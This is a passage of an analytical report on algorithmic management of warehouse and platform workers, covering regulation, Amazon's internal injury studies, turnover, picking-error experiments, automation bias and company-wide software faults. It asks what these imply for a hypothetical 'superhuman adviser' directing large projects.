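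Employers often point out that if disclosure rules show a courier exactly how the software scores her, she can work to the score instead of the job. Privacy International's *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work* calls for a public register listing every algorithm used to manage workers, how much weight it gives to each input, and whether its decisions are advisory or binding. Companies often keep such details secret to prevent gaming, but this doesn't seem to work very well, since Amazon's workers and Uber's drivers both learned enough to game the systems anyway. Secrecy also makes bargaining harder, because workers can't negotiate over a formula they have never seen.

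### Ordinary employees in Europe and the United States

The directive covers only platform work. Most workers directed by software are ordinary employees, and existing EU law protects them unevenly. The AI Act does not cover management software that falls outside its definition of AI. Aloisi and De Stefano point out that a system can also comply with data protection law while setting unreasonable targets.

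The European Commission intends to fill some of these gaps with a Quality Jobs Act. On 20 July 2026, it opened a second round of consultation with unions and employers, with algorithmic management among five priorities (European Commission, *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act*, 2026). In August, Angene noted in *The EU Quality Jobs Act* (2026) that the Commission had not settled the law's structure and might not propose measures in all five areas. Roxana Mînzatu, the commissioner responsible, hoped the Commission would adopt the text in early December. The text had not appeared by 1 December, when 800 workers rallied outside the Commission's headquarters to demand a stronger law, according to EFBWW, a federation of building workers' unions.

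When the Commission adopts the act, it will still be only a proposal, and the European Parliament and the member states must then agree on it. The Platform Work Directive took almost three years to get through that stage. Member states then had two years to write it into national law, and 23 of the 27 missed the deadline.

Several American states regulate warehouse quotas directly. California's law, in force since 2022, requires large employers to give workers a written description of any quota they must meet and of what may happen if they miss it. It also forbids quotas that keep workers from taking meal and rest breaks, using the restroom or following safety rules. New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon have passed similar laws.

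These laws don't forbid quotas as such, and employers can dispute whether they have any. In 2024 California's labor commissioner fined Amazon about $5.9 million for failing to give workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. Amazon argued that it had none, because it compared workers with their peers. The commissioner treated the comparison as a quota, and Amazon appealed. If a quota law gave each worker ten more minutes away from the workstation in a ten-hour shift, it would directly reduce working time by less than 2%.

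Governor Gavin Newsom signed a newer California law, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026. From 1 July 2027, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone, and if they rely primarily on one, a person must corroborate its output. Merchant (2026), in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, reports that Newsom also signed a law banning tools that infer workers' emotions and another banning AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms.

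It is unclear how much difference the corroboration rule will make. In 2018 a lawyer for Amazon wrote that its system generated warnings and terminations over productivity without input from supervisors. Amazon later said that supervisors could override it. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) argues that California has now written that arrangement into law, since the software still calculates the rate and logs the idle time, and a manager checks the result against the software's own figures. A manager with 200 cases to approve in a morning probably won't ask the workers what happened.

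### Consultation in three German firms

Workers can also help set the terms before a system is installed. In *Exploring win‑win outcomes of algorithmic management*, the OECD tested this in a laboratory experiment with workers from three German manufacturing firms. The researchers altered a simulated management system in ways that affected both the firm's productivity and the quality of the jobs. Workers, managers and members of the works councils, which German employees elect to represent them, then discussed how the system should work.

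The groups agreed on a design that they judged would preserve the productivity gains and make the jobs better. Aloisi and De Stefano go further and describe the result as showing that consultation did preserve the gains. But the system was a simulation, so the experiment could show what people would agree to, not how much a factory would produce after months of using the design. The OECD itself calls for further research with more participants, industries and countries.

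The agreement still suggests that managers did not expect the design workers preferred to lower output, since they would have had good reason to reject it if they had. German firms are a favorable setting for such agreement, however, because works councils have legal rights over the introduction of monitoring technology, and managers are used to negotiating with them. Aloisi and De Stefano add that workers have no real influence if they hear about a system shortly before the employer installs it. They want collective bargaining to cover whether an employer introduces the system, as well as how it works.

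### Stopping the software or changing its terms

In nearly all these cases, the terms of the work changed but the software remained in use. France's regulator led Amazon to drop one indicator and loosen another, but the scanners still direct the work. Drivers who log off together come back online when the fare rises. The European directive gives couriers the right to a human review, but they still receive their orders through the app.

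This evidence comes from workplaces that use such software, so it omits any where resistance prevented its adoption. In the OECD's survey, managers commonly cited staff resistance as a reason for not adopting the tools, which suggests that some such workplaces exist. Resistance may be most effective before installation, when an employer can avoid the conflict by not buying the software.

Whether the holder of a superhuman adviser could settle such disputes depends partly on how much the advice is worth. Suppose a factory adds $100 million a year to the value of its materials and pays $60 million in wages. If better direction raises the total by 10%, a pay rise of one-sixth uses up the whole gain. If it doubles the total, the owner can double everyone's wages and still keep an extra $40 million. More useful advice therefore makes it easier to buy cooperation from people who object only to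 the terms, but higher pay may not win over those who object to the purpose of the work.

Even a dispute that money can settle takes time. If a country expects its adviser to put it a year ahead of its rivals, a three-month strike at the only factory that makes a critical part could use up a quarter of that lead. The workers there would know this and could ask for a lot.

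## What does machine-paced work do to health and turnover?

A picker gets some rest for her arms and back while she walks between shelves, waits for an order or looks for the right shelf. When software and robots remove these breaks, she repeats the same few movements for most of the shift, so the strain on her back can rise even if each movement becomes safer.

Suppose a warehouse worker spends 18 seconds walking to each item and 18 seconds handling it, which makes 100 items an hour. If robots bring the shelves to her and she still takes 18 seconds to handle each item, she handles 200 an hour. Better shelf heights might make each lift 10% easier on her back, but the total load would still rise by 80% (2 × 0.9 = 1.8). The usual injury from this kind of load is a musculoskeletal disorder, a strain or sprain from repetition, awkward postures or heavy lifting. These disorders make up more than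 half of the injuries at Amazon that need more than first aid.

### Robots and injuries at Amazon

Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2025), in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, tested whether robots make warehouses safer, using injury records from 141 Amazon warehouses between 2016 and 2020. They estimated that robots reduced severe injuries, which keep a worker off the job, by 40% but increased other injuries by 77%. A warehouse that started with 50 of each would then have 30 severe injuries and about 89 others. Robots would reduce total injuries only if more than about two-thirds had been severe to begin with.

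Burtch and his colleagues attribute at least part of the rise in minor injuries to a faster pace. In the busiest periods, such as Amazon's Prime Day sale, sprains and strains increased more in robotic warehouses than in others. The team also analyzed thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. Those who worked with robots called the job "not physically exhausting", but some had to pick two to three times as fast as people in traditional warehouses, and some described burnout, according to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer*.

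An earlier investigation seems to contradict the fall in severe injuries. The news organization Reveal found that serious injuries were more than 50% more common at warehouses with robots between 2016 and 2019, according to Marketplace's *Amazon automation could be making some warehouse jobs more dangerous* (2020). But Reveal's *What are injury rates like at Amazon warehouses?* (2020) counts an injury as serious if it led to time off or restricted duties, while Burtch's team counted restricted duties as non-severe. Amazon says that its robotic sites had lower injury rates in 2022, including for injuries that led to lost working time. This is a simple comparison, and the sites may also differ in other ways, such as the weight of the goods.

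Whether an injury counts as severe depends partly on the employer. If a manager gives a picker with a sprained wrist a desk job instead of sending her home, her injury is recorded as "non-severe" although her wrist is no better. Amazon seems to use such "light duty" often. The Nation (2024) cites a rate of 5.1 light-duty injuries per 100 employees at Amazon, against 1.6 in the rest of the industry. Relabeling may therefore explain some of the pattern that Burtch's team found. Because relabeling doesn't change the total number of injuries, it could explain the whole pattern only if severe injuries had once made up two-thirds of that total.

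The study also can't isolate the effect of software direction. The robots came with software that decides which shelves arrive and when, and Amazon expected more from the people working beside the robots. Pickers in the traditional warehouses also followed instructions from software, so the study compares two kinds of software-directed work.

### Project Soteria

In the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, injury rates at Amazon's warehouses fell 40% below their 2019 level. The company set up an internal study, Project Soteria, to find out why. Its team analyzed 42 possible factors, using data on about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks. According to documents obtained by the Senate HELP Committee, injury risk rose with the number of orders at a site, the number of items a worker handled per hour and the total weight lifted. In some warehouses, a worker's risk doubled after a first warning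 for slowness. The team attributed this to stress and fear of dismissal.

Amazon had temporarily stopped disciplining workers for slowness that spring and allowed unlimited unpaid time off. The Soteria team concluded that both policies had helped, and estimated that 15 extra hours of flexible time off made a worker 15% less likely to report an injury. Some of that drop may reflect fewer reports rather than fewer injuries, since a worker who can stay home with a sore shoulder may never mention it. The team asked to keep the pause in discipline while it continued its research, and to test more generous time off. Amazon's leaders refused both requests and asked for ideas that would not reduce productivity.

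The team then calculated that pickers in robotic warehouses could pick 341 items an hour instead of 282 without more injuries. But this would require full staffing, more than seven times as much unpaid time off, and a large increase in written warnings, among other changes. The increase in warnings is hard to reconcile with the team's finding that injury risk rises after a warning.

A 2021 trial of job rotation at an Amazon warehouse in Washington State was more promising. Pickers spent at least a quarter of each shift on a different task, and their musculoskeletal injuries fell by half. Their average speed dropped at first from 300 items an hour to 260, but by the end of the trial it was higher than at the start. The trial covered only one warehouse for about three months, and the committee found no evidence that Amazon made the program permanent, although the company says it uses some form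 of rotation. If the result holds elsewhere, a better planner could achieve similar gains by changing who does which tasks and when.

Amazon says it never used Soteria's analysis, and that its own economists found it flawed. In 2022 another internal team, Core AI, examined the data and found no statistically significant sign that speed causes injuries. Workers who averaged 250 items an hour had just over half the injury rate of those who averaged 100. Core AI suggested that some people are "frail", meaning both slower and more likely to get hurt.

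Core AI acknowledged that this comparison couldn't follow individuals over time, so a worker who slowed down because her back already hurt would count as evidence that slow people get injured. People who can't physically sustain a fast pace may also leave, so that the fast workers who remain are unusually robust. Core AI also had no data on the speed Amazon expected of each worker, and noted that a high target might make people rush and get hurt.

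The criticism of Soteria is fair too. An Amazon economist testified that it had not properly accounted for other causes, and the pandemic changed many things in the warehouses at once. An experiment could have given stronger evidence than either analysis. Soteria had proposed a pilot in which robots would wait 10 to 15 seconds before bringing the next shelf, but Core AI recommended against it and Amazon did not run it.

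Amazon also points to a court case in Washington State, where the labor regulator had cited it for dangerous working conditions. After six weeks of testimony, some of it about Soteria, a judge threw out the citations and ruled that the regulator had not established that Amazon's pace of work was hazardous. The ruling survived a first appeal and is a serious setback for the regulator's case, but it doesn't show that the pace is safe.

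### Project Elderwand

Around 2021, a second internal study, Project Elderwand, estimated how many items a picker in a robotic warehouse could handle without too much risk to the lower back. It set the upper limit at 1,940 in a ten-hour shift, or about 216 an hour after breaks. The average picker handled 2,398 a shift, and at some sites the number could exceed 3,000.

The project's estimates of the benefit are inconsistent. It predicted that the limit would lower the risk of musculoskeletal disorders by 19.1%. That is exactly the share of picks the limit would remove, (2,398 − 1,940) / 2,398, so the team seems to have assumed that risk falls in proportion to the number of picks. But it also estimated that every 100 extra items raises injury risk by 0.7% to 0.9%, which implies that removing 458 picks would lower the risk by only about 3% to 4%. The effect on staffing is clearer, because Amazon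 would need about 24% more picking shifts to handle the same orders.

Under Elderwand, software would enforce the limit by pausing a picker's assignments and telling her to rest if she worked too fast. Amazon approved a small trial and says it showed the intervention was ineffective. However, an Amazon witness testified that the software had been unable to enforce the limit, and the project's document had already described the trial as too small to measure any effect on injuries. The trial is therefore very weak evidence on whether fewer picks would protect workers' backs. Amazon kept a milder program that suggests a 30-second break every hour. According to an internal Amazon document, that program has not reduced these injuries.

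Even without a precise safe limit, these numbers leave little room to multiply output by making pickers work faster. Ten times the average would be almost 24,000 items a shift, or one every 1.35 seconds. To get ten times as many orders from the same pickers, an adviser would have to find a way to fill each order with far fewer human movements.

### Current injury rates

*Failure to Deliver* (2025), by the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, analyzes the injury data that Amazon must report to the federal government. Amazon had 6.0 injuries per 100 full-time workers in 2024, compared with 6.5 in 2023 and 6.6 in 2020. Amazon reports a much bigger improvement, with the injury rate in its US warehousing operations falling by 39% in the six years to 2025, including 16% in the last year.

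Amazon measures from 2019, before the pandemic, while the unions measure from 2020, when injuries were unusually low. The two accounts also emphasize different injuries. Amazon reports that its rate of injuries causing missed work fell by 79% over the six years. In the unions' figures, that rate has fallen by more than half since 2020, but light-duty injuries have risen by at least a third and made up 4.5 of the 6.0 in 2024. The change across Amazon's warehouses as a whole thus resembles what Burtch's team found for robots, and it raises the same doubt about relabeling.

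Senate staff calculated that the injury rate at Amazon's warehouses in 2023 was over 30% higher than the industry average and nearly twice the rate at other companies' warehouses. The second gap is wider because the industry average includes Amazon, which employs more than a third of American warehouse workers. Amazon prefers to compare itself with employers of more than 1,000 people, since its large warehouses average 1,400. That comparison is reasonable if big warehouses are riskier for reasons unrelated to pace, but Amazon is probably a large part of the comparison group there too.

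Amazon also argues that speed cannot be causing injuries, because its deliveries have become faster while injuries have fallen. This is weak evidence about the effect of faster picking. As the company itself explains, deliveries became faster mainly because it moved products closer to customers, and a parcel that travels a shorter distance can arrive a day sooner without anyone picking it faster.

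### Exhaustion and job strain

Software can also exhaust workers without injuring them. Eurofound used its 2024 survey of EU employees to study job strain, which it defines as a job's demands exceeding the resources, such as autonomy and support, that a worker has to meet them. Employees under algorithmic management reported more strain than others. The link was strongest for automated scheduling and performance monitoring, and weakest for software that allocates tasks. Workers in strained jobs who were also monitored by software reported more exhaustion, more conflict between work and family, and less engagement than either condition alone would predict, though this extra effect was small.

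In a second European survey, Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) found that systems that direct how people do tasks, and how fast, had the strongest links to lost discretion and more intense work. This is compatible with Eurofound's result, despite the apparent disagreement about which kind of software is worst, because Eurofound asked whether a program allocates tasks, and a program can do that without dictating each step or setting the pace. If these findings apply to a superhuman adviser, assigning jobs would be easier on people than the step-by-step direction that could turn novices into experts.

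*Unfulfilled* (Kowalski, 2025) surveyed more than 1,500 hourly workers at 16 warehouses of one American retailer. They did the same work, but their warehouses used either robots, conveyor belts or hand-pulled carts. Compared with the cart workers, those with robots were less satisfied, had less say over their work and less support from colleagues, and were more inclined to quit. They gave much the same answers as the conveyor workers. Conveyors are a far older technology, so the harm may come less from algorithms than from having any machine set the pace.

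None of these surveys can prove that software caused the difference. Employers may install monitoring where work is already hectic, and exhausted workers may notice the monitoring more. Kowalski's comparison is the best controlled, since the employer and the tasks were the same, but the retailer did not assign workers to warehouses at random.

### Deadlines on the road

Machine-paced work can lead to traffic accidents when couriers hurry, as well as injuries such as shoulder strain when pickers tire. Suppose a bicycle courier has 12 minutes to take a meal 5 kilometers, which means averaging 25 km/h. If the restaurant hands over the food two minutes late and the app doesn't extend the deadline, she has to average 30 km/h through the same traffic and red lights. The app could add two minutes, but if it pays her per delivery, she has a reason to rush even without a deadline.

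Injury figures for Amazon's deliveries conflict, partly because they cover different people. Many of the drivers who deliver its parcels work for contractors. The Verge's *workers delivering Amazon’s packages are injured at a ‘shocking rate’* reports, citing the Strategic Organizing Center, that an estimated 18.3% of these subcontractors had recorded injuries in 2021, and that some of Amazon's delivery workers were more than twice as likely to get hurt as those who delivered for other companies. The operators blamed intense quotas and pressure. Amazon says its own courier operations had 6.3 injuries per 100 workers in 2023, against an industry average of 9.7. Neither figure shows how many injuries came from deadlines rather than dogs, stairs, heavy boxes or other drivers.

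Software can make the same job safer. Amazon's vans have cameras that detect unsafe driving and give the driver tips at the next stop, and its app warns of road hazards and pets. The company says it also allows extra time for route planning and vehicle checks in winter storms.

### Direction and pace

An employer that directs work by software still chooses the pace, and the evidence of physical harm is mostly about that choice. The program that sends a picker 266 items an hour could as easily send her 216. Elderwand's plan would have used software to make people rest, which a busy human supervisor might forget to do.

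Comparing busy and quiet weeks under the same system gives some idea of the effect of pace. The Strategic Organizing Center's *Same Day Injury* found that injuries at Amazon's warehouses rose by as much as 59% during peak periods in 2023, such as Prime Day and Cyber Monday. The software presumably changed little in those weeks, but orders rose sharply. Amazon also adds staff and extends hours then, so faster work accounts for only part of the increase.

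The software's effects also seem to depend on where employers use it. In *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work*, Mariscal De Gante Martin, Gonzalez Vazquez and Fernandez Macias (2026) found such systems linked to lower autonomy or more intense work almost entirely in central and eastern EU countries. In the west, job quality was generally no worse with these systems. The researchers suspect that labor market institutions explain the difference, although the jobs may also differ.

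Machine direction has one effect of its own, because the scans that guide the work also make a high pace easier to enforce. A superhuman adviser could set a safer pace than Amazon's managers do and arrange the work so that fewer people got hurt, but whether it did would depend on what its owner asked for.

### The warning about running out of workers

Turnover is the number of workers who leave in a year as a share of the average workforce. At Amazon's warehouses it was 123% in 2019 and 159% in 2020, according to a leaked internal memo described in *Amazon’s warehouse problems?* (Mellor, 2022). The figures for American transportation and warehousing as a whole were 46% and 59%. Turnover can exceed 100% even when some people stay for years, because other posts change hands several times in a year.

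Nobody has shown how much of this turnover comes from software. Low pay, long commutes and temporary jobs also make people leave, and the pandemic pushed up turnover across the sector. Kowalski's survey suggests that machine pacing contributes, but it measured intentions to quit, and many people who intend to quit don't do so.

The memo, from mid-2021, warned that if Amazon continued "business as usual", it would use up the available supply of workers for its US warehouses by 2024. It forecast that the Phoenix area would run out by the end of 2021 and the area east of Los Angeles a year later. It estimated that each extra dollar of hourly minimum pay would add 7% to the pool of potential recruits, and that returning turnover to its 2019 level would delay the shortage by three years. Amazon said that the memo was one of many drafts, that nobody had used it to make decisions and that hiring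 was going well in both places.

Amazon did not run out of workers. Its operations now employ over a million people worldwide, more than twice as many as in 2019. Full-time operations staff earn an average base wage of more than $23 an hour, while new hires in the United States started at an average of $18 in 2022. A former manager in Phoenix said Amazon became so worried about losing people that it dropped many of its rules, and it was "almost impossible to get fired". By 2022 Amazon was also trying to sublet warehouse space it no longer needed, so it probably had to hire fewer people than assumed in the memo. The memo's forecast was for what would happen if Amazon changed nothing, and it may have been right about that.

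High turnover costs output even when replacements are easy to find. Suppose an employer has 100,000 posts and turnover of 150%, about the rate that the Senate HELP Committee's *Appendix C* gives for Amazon. It must hire 150,000 people a year. If each produces 30% less than an experienced worker for the first six weeks, the loss is

150,000 × 6 weeks × 0.30 = 270,000 worker-weeks.

A workforce of 100,000 people supplies 5.2 million worker-weeks a year, so the employer loses about 5% of its output. At the wider industry's turnover rate of 59%, it would lose about 2%. Neither figure includes the time experienced staff spend on training or the days a post is vacant.

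The loss is this small because the job is quick to learn. At 150% turnover, workers stay eight months on average. If the job took a year to master, as many skilled trades do, most recruits would probably leave before they were fully productive, and an adviser that taught newcomers faster would help a great deal. In the warehouse, cutting the learning period from six weeks to one would bring the loss below 1%, but it would also give the employer even less reason to slow the pace to keep people.

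## Which errors does software direction remove, and which does it add?

An experienced warehouse picker occasionally takes a blue shirt when the screen shows a green one. This is a slip, a mistake in carrying out a correct instruction. If the screen shows green when the customer ordered blue, the instruction is wrong. If the picker's order form lists blue and she sends the green shirt anyway because the screen showed green, she has failed to question a wrong instruction. A shared error happens when one software fault makes many workers err in the same way at once, as when an update swaps the color codes for every shirt in every warehouse.

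Software direction can prevent many slips. But the more closely people follow the software, the more depends on its instructions being right.

### How many slips it prevents

In *Comparative Study of Selected Order-Picking Methods*, Łopuszyński, Janusz and Karwat (2025) had students collect balls from labeled bins in a laboratory in Wrocław, Poland. Each student filled five orders of five balls with each system they tried. One system was a printed list. Another lit a lamp at the right bin, and the student pressed a button beside the lamp to confirm the pick. In the third, a rotating lamp pointed a beam at the bin, and the student scanned the bin's barcode with a wrist-worn scanner.

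| Guidance | Students | Wrong picks | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed list | 28 | 48 of 700 | 6.86% |
| Lamp at each bin, with button | 71 | 41 of 1,775 | 2.31% |
| Light beam, with barcode scan | 71 | 21 of 1,775 | 1.18% |

The lamps with buttons were the fastest system. Practice may explain part of the improvement over paper, because the students who used the printed list did so on the first day and filled the same orders with the lights on the second.

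Most of the errors with the lamps happened because some students misunderstood which bin a lamp marked and took the ball from the bin above it instead of the one below. The button didn't catch this, since pressing it showed only that the student had found the lamp. The barcode scan was a better check because the beam turned red and the system didn't advance if a student scanned the wrong bin.

Such checks can prevent many errors. In an earlier experiment that Łopuszyński and colleagues summarize, twelve people did ten tasks with each of four systems. They made 161 wrong picks with a paper list alone, 59 with a paper list and a scanner, 30 with lamps, and 30 with a head-mounted display that had its own automatic check. Adding the scanner therefore removed 102 errors, more than three-quarters of the 131 that the best systems removed, but the paper list with a scanner was also the slowest method.

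Poor equipment can cancel the benefit of guidance. Funk, Sahami Shirazi and colleagues timed 16 novices picking Lego bricks in *Pick from Here!* (2015). The novices took 3.55 minutes on average when a projector lit up the right compartment, 6.81 with voice instructions, 7.11 with paper and 15.31 with a head-mounted display. The display also produced the most errors, probably because the headset slipped and its picture lagged behind the wearer's movements. The other three methods did not differ measurably in errors. All the errors with the projector came from one person, who ignored the number of bricks to take.

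### From the laboratory to the warehouse

Working warehouses have far lower error rates than these laboratories. At a food distributor in the southeastern United States, 132 pickers made 2.44 errors per 1,000 cases over six weeks, about one twenty-eighth of the Wrocław students' error rate with paper. The company then introduced a voice system that alerted pickers immediately when they made a mistake, and over the next eight weeks the rate fell to 0.94 errors per 1,000 cases.

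The proportional improvements are much closer. Voice guidance cut the distributor's errors by 61%, and the lamps in Wrocław cut errors by 66% compared with paper. The laboratory trials may therefore be a reasonable guide to the share of errors that guidance removes, but they greatly overstate the number of errors avoided. The distributor avoided 1.5 errors per 1,000 cases, while the Wrocław result would suggest about 45.

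Warehouse records can also miscount errors, because companies often rely on customers' complaints to count them. Helm, Malikova and Kembro (2023), in *Rooting out the root causes of order fulfilment errors*, studied six companies, five in Sweden and one in Belgium, that had installed cameras to trace orders through the warehouse. One company investigated 70 complaints and concluded that 32.5% were due to mistakes made outside the warehouse, such as in transport or when the customer unpacked the goods. Another put the share at about 40%. Other errors never reach the records, especially when a picker sends too many items, presumably because few customers complain about that.

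### Wrong instructions that look like slips

At one of these companies, machines brought the goods to the picker and a screen showed what to take. A memory fault occasionally stopped the screen from updating for a few seconds, so pickers followed the old instruction and took the wrong items for the next order. A worn button on the same equipment sometimes confirmed a pick that nobody had made. Until the company watched the video, it had assumed confused or distracted workers were making these errors.

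Human mistakes were still by far the most common cause of errors inside the six warehouses. But a company that blames every error on its workers will retrain them and leave faulty screens unfixed. A superhuman adviser that learned from that company's records would also reach the wrong conclusion, unless it noticed that errors clustered at certain screens.

Helm and colleagues also cite an older case in which someone had mixed up two shelf location signs. The pickers heard each location through a headset, without a description of the product, and "blindly" took whatever was there. "Shelf 12" is quicker to say than "Shelf 12, tomato soup", but a picker who hears only "Shelf 12" can't tell that the beans in front of her are wrong. A more capable planner would have no more information about the signs, but it could include the product name.

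### Who questions a faulty aid?

People often follow a wrong instruction even when they have the information to spot the error. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated aid and discount evidence that contradicts it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it leads people both to act on wrong advice and to overlook problems the system fails to flag.

To measure automation bias, researchers have to separate the errors an aid causes from those people would have made anyway. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, describes one method, in which people give their own judgment before seeing the advice, and researchers count how often wrong advice overturns a correct judgment. Suppose 80 out of 100 people are right at first, and 12 of them switch to the wrong answer after seeing wrong advice. The automation bias rate is then 12 in 80, or 15%.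 If the other 20 keep their wrong answers, 32 people end up wrong, but the aid misled only 12 of them.

It is unclear whether experience protects people from automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* calls the evidence on inexperience, workload and time pressure inconclusive. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four others. Five of the nine recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, who had no stake in the answer and good reason to finish quickly. Three studies that tested experts on tasks like their real work found much weaker evidence of bias, and the four that found no bias also tested experts on suitable tasks. This suggests expertise helps, but the experts also had more reason to care about the answer.

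*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a sample from the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public on an identification task. When the AI gave wrong advice on easy cases, the West Point participants had about 61% lower odds of following it than the public, after adjustment for age, sex, attitudes to AI and performance in practice rounds. If 20% of the public followed the bad advice, for example, about 9% of the West Point group would. The true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. The comparison also can't separate the effect of military training from the effect of how the academy selects its students.

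The effort it takes to correct software also affects whether people do it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work. A warehouse picker judged on items per hour loses time whenever she stops to question an instruction on the screen.

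Her deference may be sensible. Suppose one instruction in 1,000 is wrong, checking each instruction takes five seconds, and an unnoticed error takes 20 minutes to fix. Checking all 1,000 would take 83 minutes and save 20. If a superhuman adviser were wrong once in 100,000 instructions, people would spend 139 hours checking for each error they caught. They would be right to stop checking, except where an error could injure someone or ruin something expensive, and they would then follow the few wrong instructions without question.

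The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that automation bias also appears to vary with accountability. In warehouses, the evidence on accountability mostly concerns slips. One company that Helm and colleagues studied mounted a camera on a single forklift, and its orders drew 80% fewer complaints than those of the average forklift, even though drivers rotated between vehicles. People are apparently more careful when they know someone may review their work. But a camera that can show a driver loaded the wrong pallet gives her no reason to question an instruction, because she can say she followed it if it turns out to be wrong.

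### Amazon's job-abandonment notices

The clearest documented case of one fault affecting workers across a whole company comes from Amazon's personnel software. In late April 2020, Amazon announced that it would end the unlimited unpaid time off it had offered early in the pandemic. Workers who wanted to stay home without penalty had a week to apply for leave. *The Amazon That Customers Don't See* (Kantor, Weise and Ashford, 2021), a New York Times investigation, traced what followed.

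In early March, a back office in Costa Rica had a backlog of almost 18,000 cases. It received 13,500 more requests in the last week of April. Approved leaves were supposed to appear automatically in the attendance software, but employees in Pune, India, had to enter them by hand. When they fell behind, the software recorded people on approved leave as absent without permission and sent them notices that Amazon would fire them for abandoning their jobs. Human resources and warehouse employees described a "blizzard" of these notices.

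Some people did lose their jobs. Dan Cavagnaro, who worked at the Staten Island warehouse, tried to return from leave, couldn't reach anyone who could help, and had lost his job by July. Amazon offered to take him back after the reporters asked about his case. Errors occasionally kept people employed instead. Amazon fired another worker at the warehouse after an argument but never processed the dismissal properly, so she received a reprimand through the app for missing work and returned.

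The attendance software treated any absence without recorded leave as unauthorized. This worked tolerably well while clerks could keep up, but failed for many people at once when they fell behind. A country that reorganized its industry around an adviser's plans would similarly strain every clerk and database involved, so it might discover many such faults in the same few months.

In *How HR mishaps left Amazon workers underpaid and out of jobs*, an interview with Brancaccio, Conlon and Garretson (2021), Kantor recounts that human resources staff in one warehouse after another told the reporters about mistaken dismissals. The staff could try to reinstate workers who came back to complain, but many workers never did, and the staff felt unable to fix the cause. Their difficulty was that they had no power to stop the software, not that they trusted it too much.

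A separate pay fault went unnoticed for longer. The New York Times' *Inside Amazon’s Worst Human Resources Problem* (2021) reports that Amazon had been underpaying workers on leave for at least a year and a half when Tara Jones, a new mother in Oklahoma, wrote to Jeff Bezos that $90 was missing from her $540 pay. The fault may have affected workers at as many as 179 other warehouses. Each worker saw only her own payslip, so a widespread fault looked to each like a single clerical mistake.

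Nobody outside Amazon knows how many people these faults affected. The company acknowledged mistaken notices and firings but suggested they were outliers. It said it had received over a million leave requests in the pandemic's first year, double what it had expected, and had tried to contact people before firing them. In October 2021 it said that, thanks to new controls, less than 1% of people on paid leave had a problem. If 1% of a million requests had a problem, that would be 10,000 cases.

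### A thousand errors a day, or a million at once

Average error rates don't show this kind of risk. Suppose 10,000 workers each do 100 tasks a day, a million in total. If each task has a one-in-a-thousand chance of an error, and the errors are independent, the workers will make about 1,000 errors a day. The total will be between 900 and 1,100 on almost every day.

Now suppose that the workers never slip, but on one day in a thousand a software fault spoils every task. The average is still 1,000 errors a day (1,000,000 / 1,000), but they all fall on the same day. Human managers fall between these two cases. If 200 managers each direct 50 workers, and each manager has a one-in-a-thousand chance of misdirecting the whole team on a given day, the average is again 1,000 errors a day.

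| Source of error | How often it happens | Errors when it happens | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent slips | Every day | About 1,000 | 1,000 |
| One manager misdirects a team | About one day in five | Usually 5,000 | 1,000 |
| One fault in software that directs everyone | One day in 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

If the company can redo 5,000 tasks a day, it can correct the slips the same day and a misdirected team's work within a day or so. Redoing a million tasks would take 200 days. There is also a 69% chance that a full year would pass without the fault, which would make the software look more reliable than it is. A comparison at the end of that year would show no errors under the software and 365,000 slips under the alternative.

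Shared errors are easier to stop than individual slips, because repairing a single fault stops them all, while a company can never repair the cause of every slip. They should also be easier to spot. If each of the 10,000 workers has only a 1% chance of noticing that something is wrong, about 100 will notice. But a fault that looks right to everyone will still go unnoticed, and spotting a fault helps only if workers can quickly reach someone with the power to halt the system, which Amazon's staff could not do.

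### Testing instructions on a few people first

The obvious precaution is to try new instructions on a small group first. Suppose the company gives a new version of the software to 100 of its 10,000 workers, who each do ten tasks an hour, and checks the results after an hour. A fault that spoils every task would cause 1,000 errors, no more than workers make on an ordinary day, instead of the million it would cause if all 10,000 used the new version for ten hours.

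Detecting subtler faults requires larger trials. If a fault doubles the error rate from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, 1,000 tasks will produce about two errors instead of one, which could easily be chance. With 10,000 tasks, the fault will produce about 20 errors instead of 10, which is harder to attribute to chance. The trial also has to include different buildings, products and shifts, because a fault may affect only some of them.

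When software writes each instruction for a particular picker at a particular moment, the company can't test the instructions in advance, only the program that writes them. Having a second copy of the program check the first wouldn't help much, since both would tend to make the same mistakes. A separately built program or a person who can see the shelf is a better check.

Some faults would not show up in any short trial. Amazon's attendance rule might have looked acceptable in a quiet month, before the surge in leave requests. A weld can hold on the day of the test and crack in its first winter. A warehouse can wait a day before it extends a new picking program to everyone, but a country that waited a winter to test its welds could lose much of the lead it hoped to gain from its adviser.

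## Does software direction work outside routine tasks?

The hardest step in the inference is from warehouse and driving work to a plan for a decisive strategic advantage, because such a plan would consist largely of long, unfamiliar jobs that depend on one another. Mistakes in these jobs may go undiscovered for months. When a warehouse picker takes the wrong item, a scanner shows her within a second, and she puts it back. But if a crew building a new kind of factory pours a foundation half a meter out of place, perhaps nobody notices until the machines arrive and don't fit, and by then other crews have built on top of it.

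An error does more damage when later steps depend on the one that went wrong. A warehouse that gets 99% of its picks right still sends out 99 correct items in every 100. But a project with 100 steps that must all go right succeeds only 37% of the time if each step has a 99% chance of success (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). If people catch and repair nine out of ten mistakes before the next step begins, the chance of a lasting mistake falls to one in 1,000 per step, and the project succeeds 90% of the time. Success therefore depends heavily on whether anyone can detect mistakes along the way.

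Researchers have tested software direction on several jobs harder or less familiar than picking, and the results get less encouraging as the jobs get harder. Nobody has tested it on a project of strategic size.

### Assembling an unfamiliar machine

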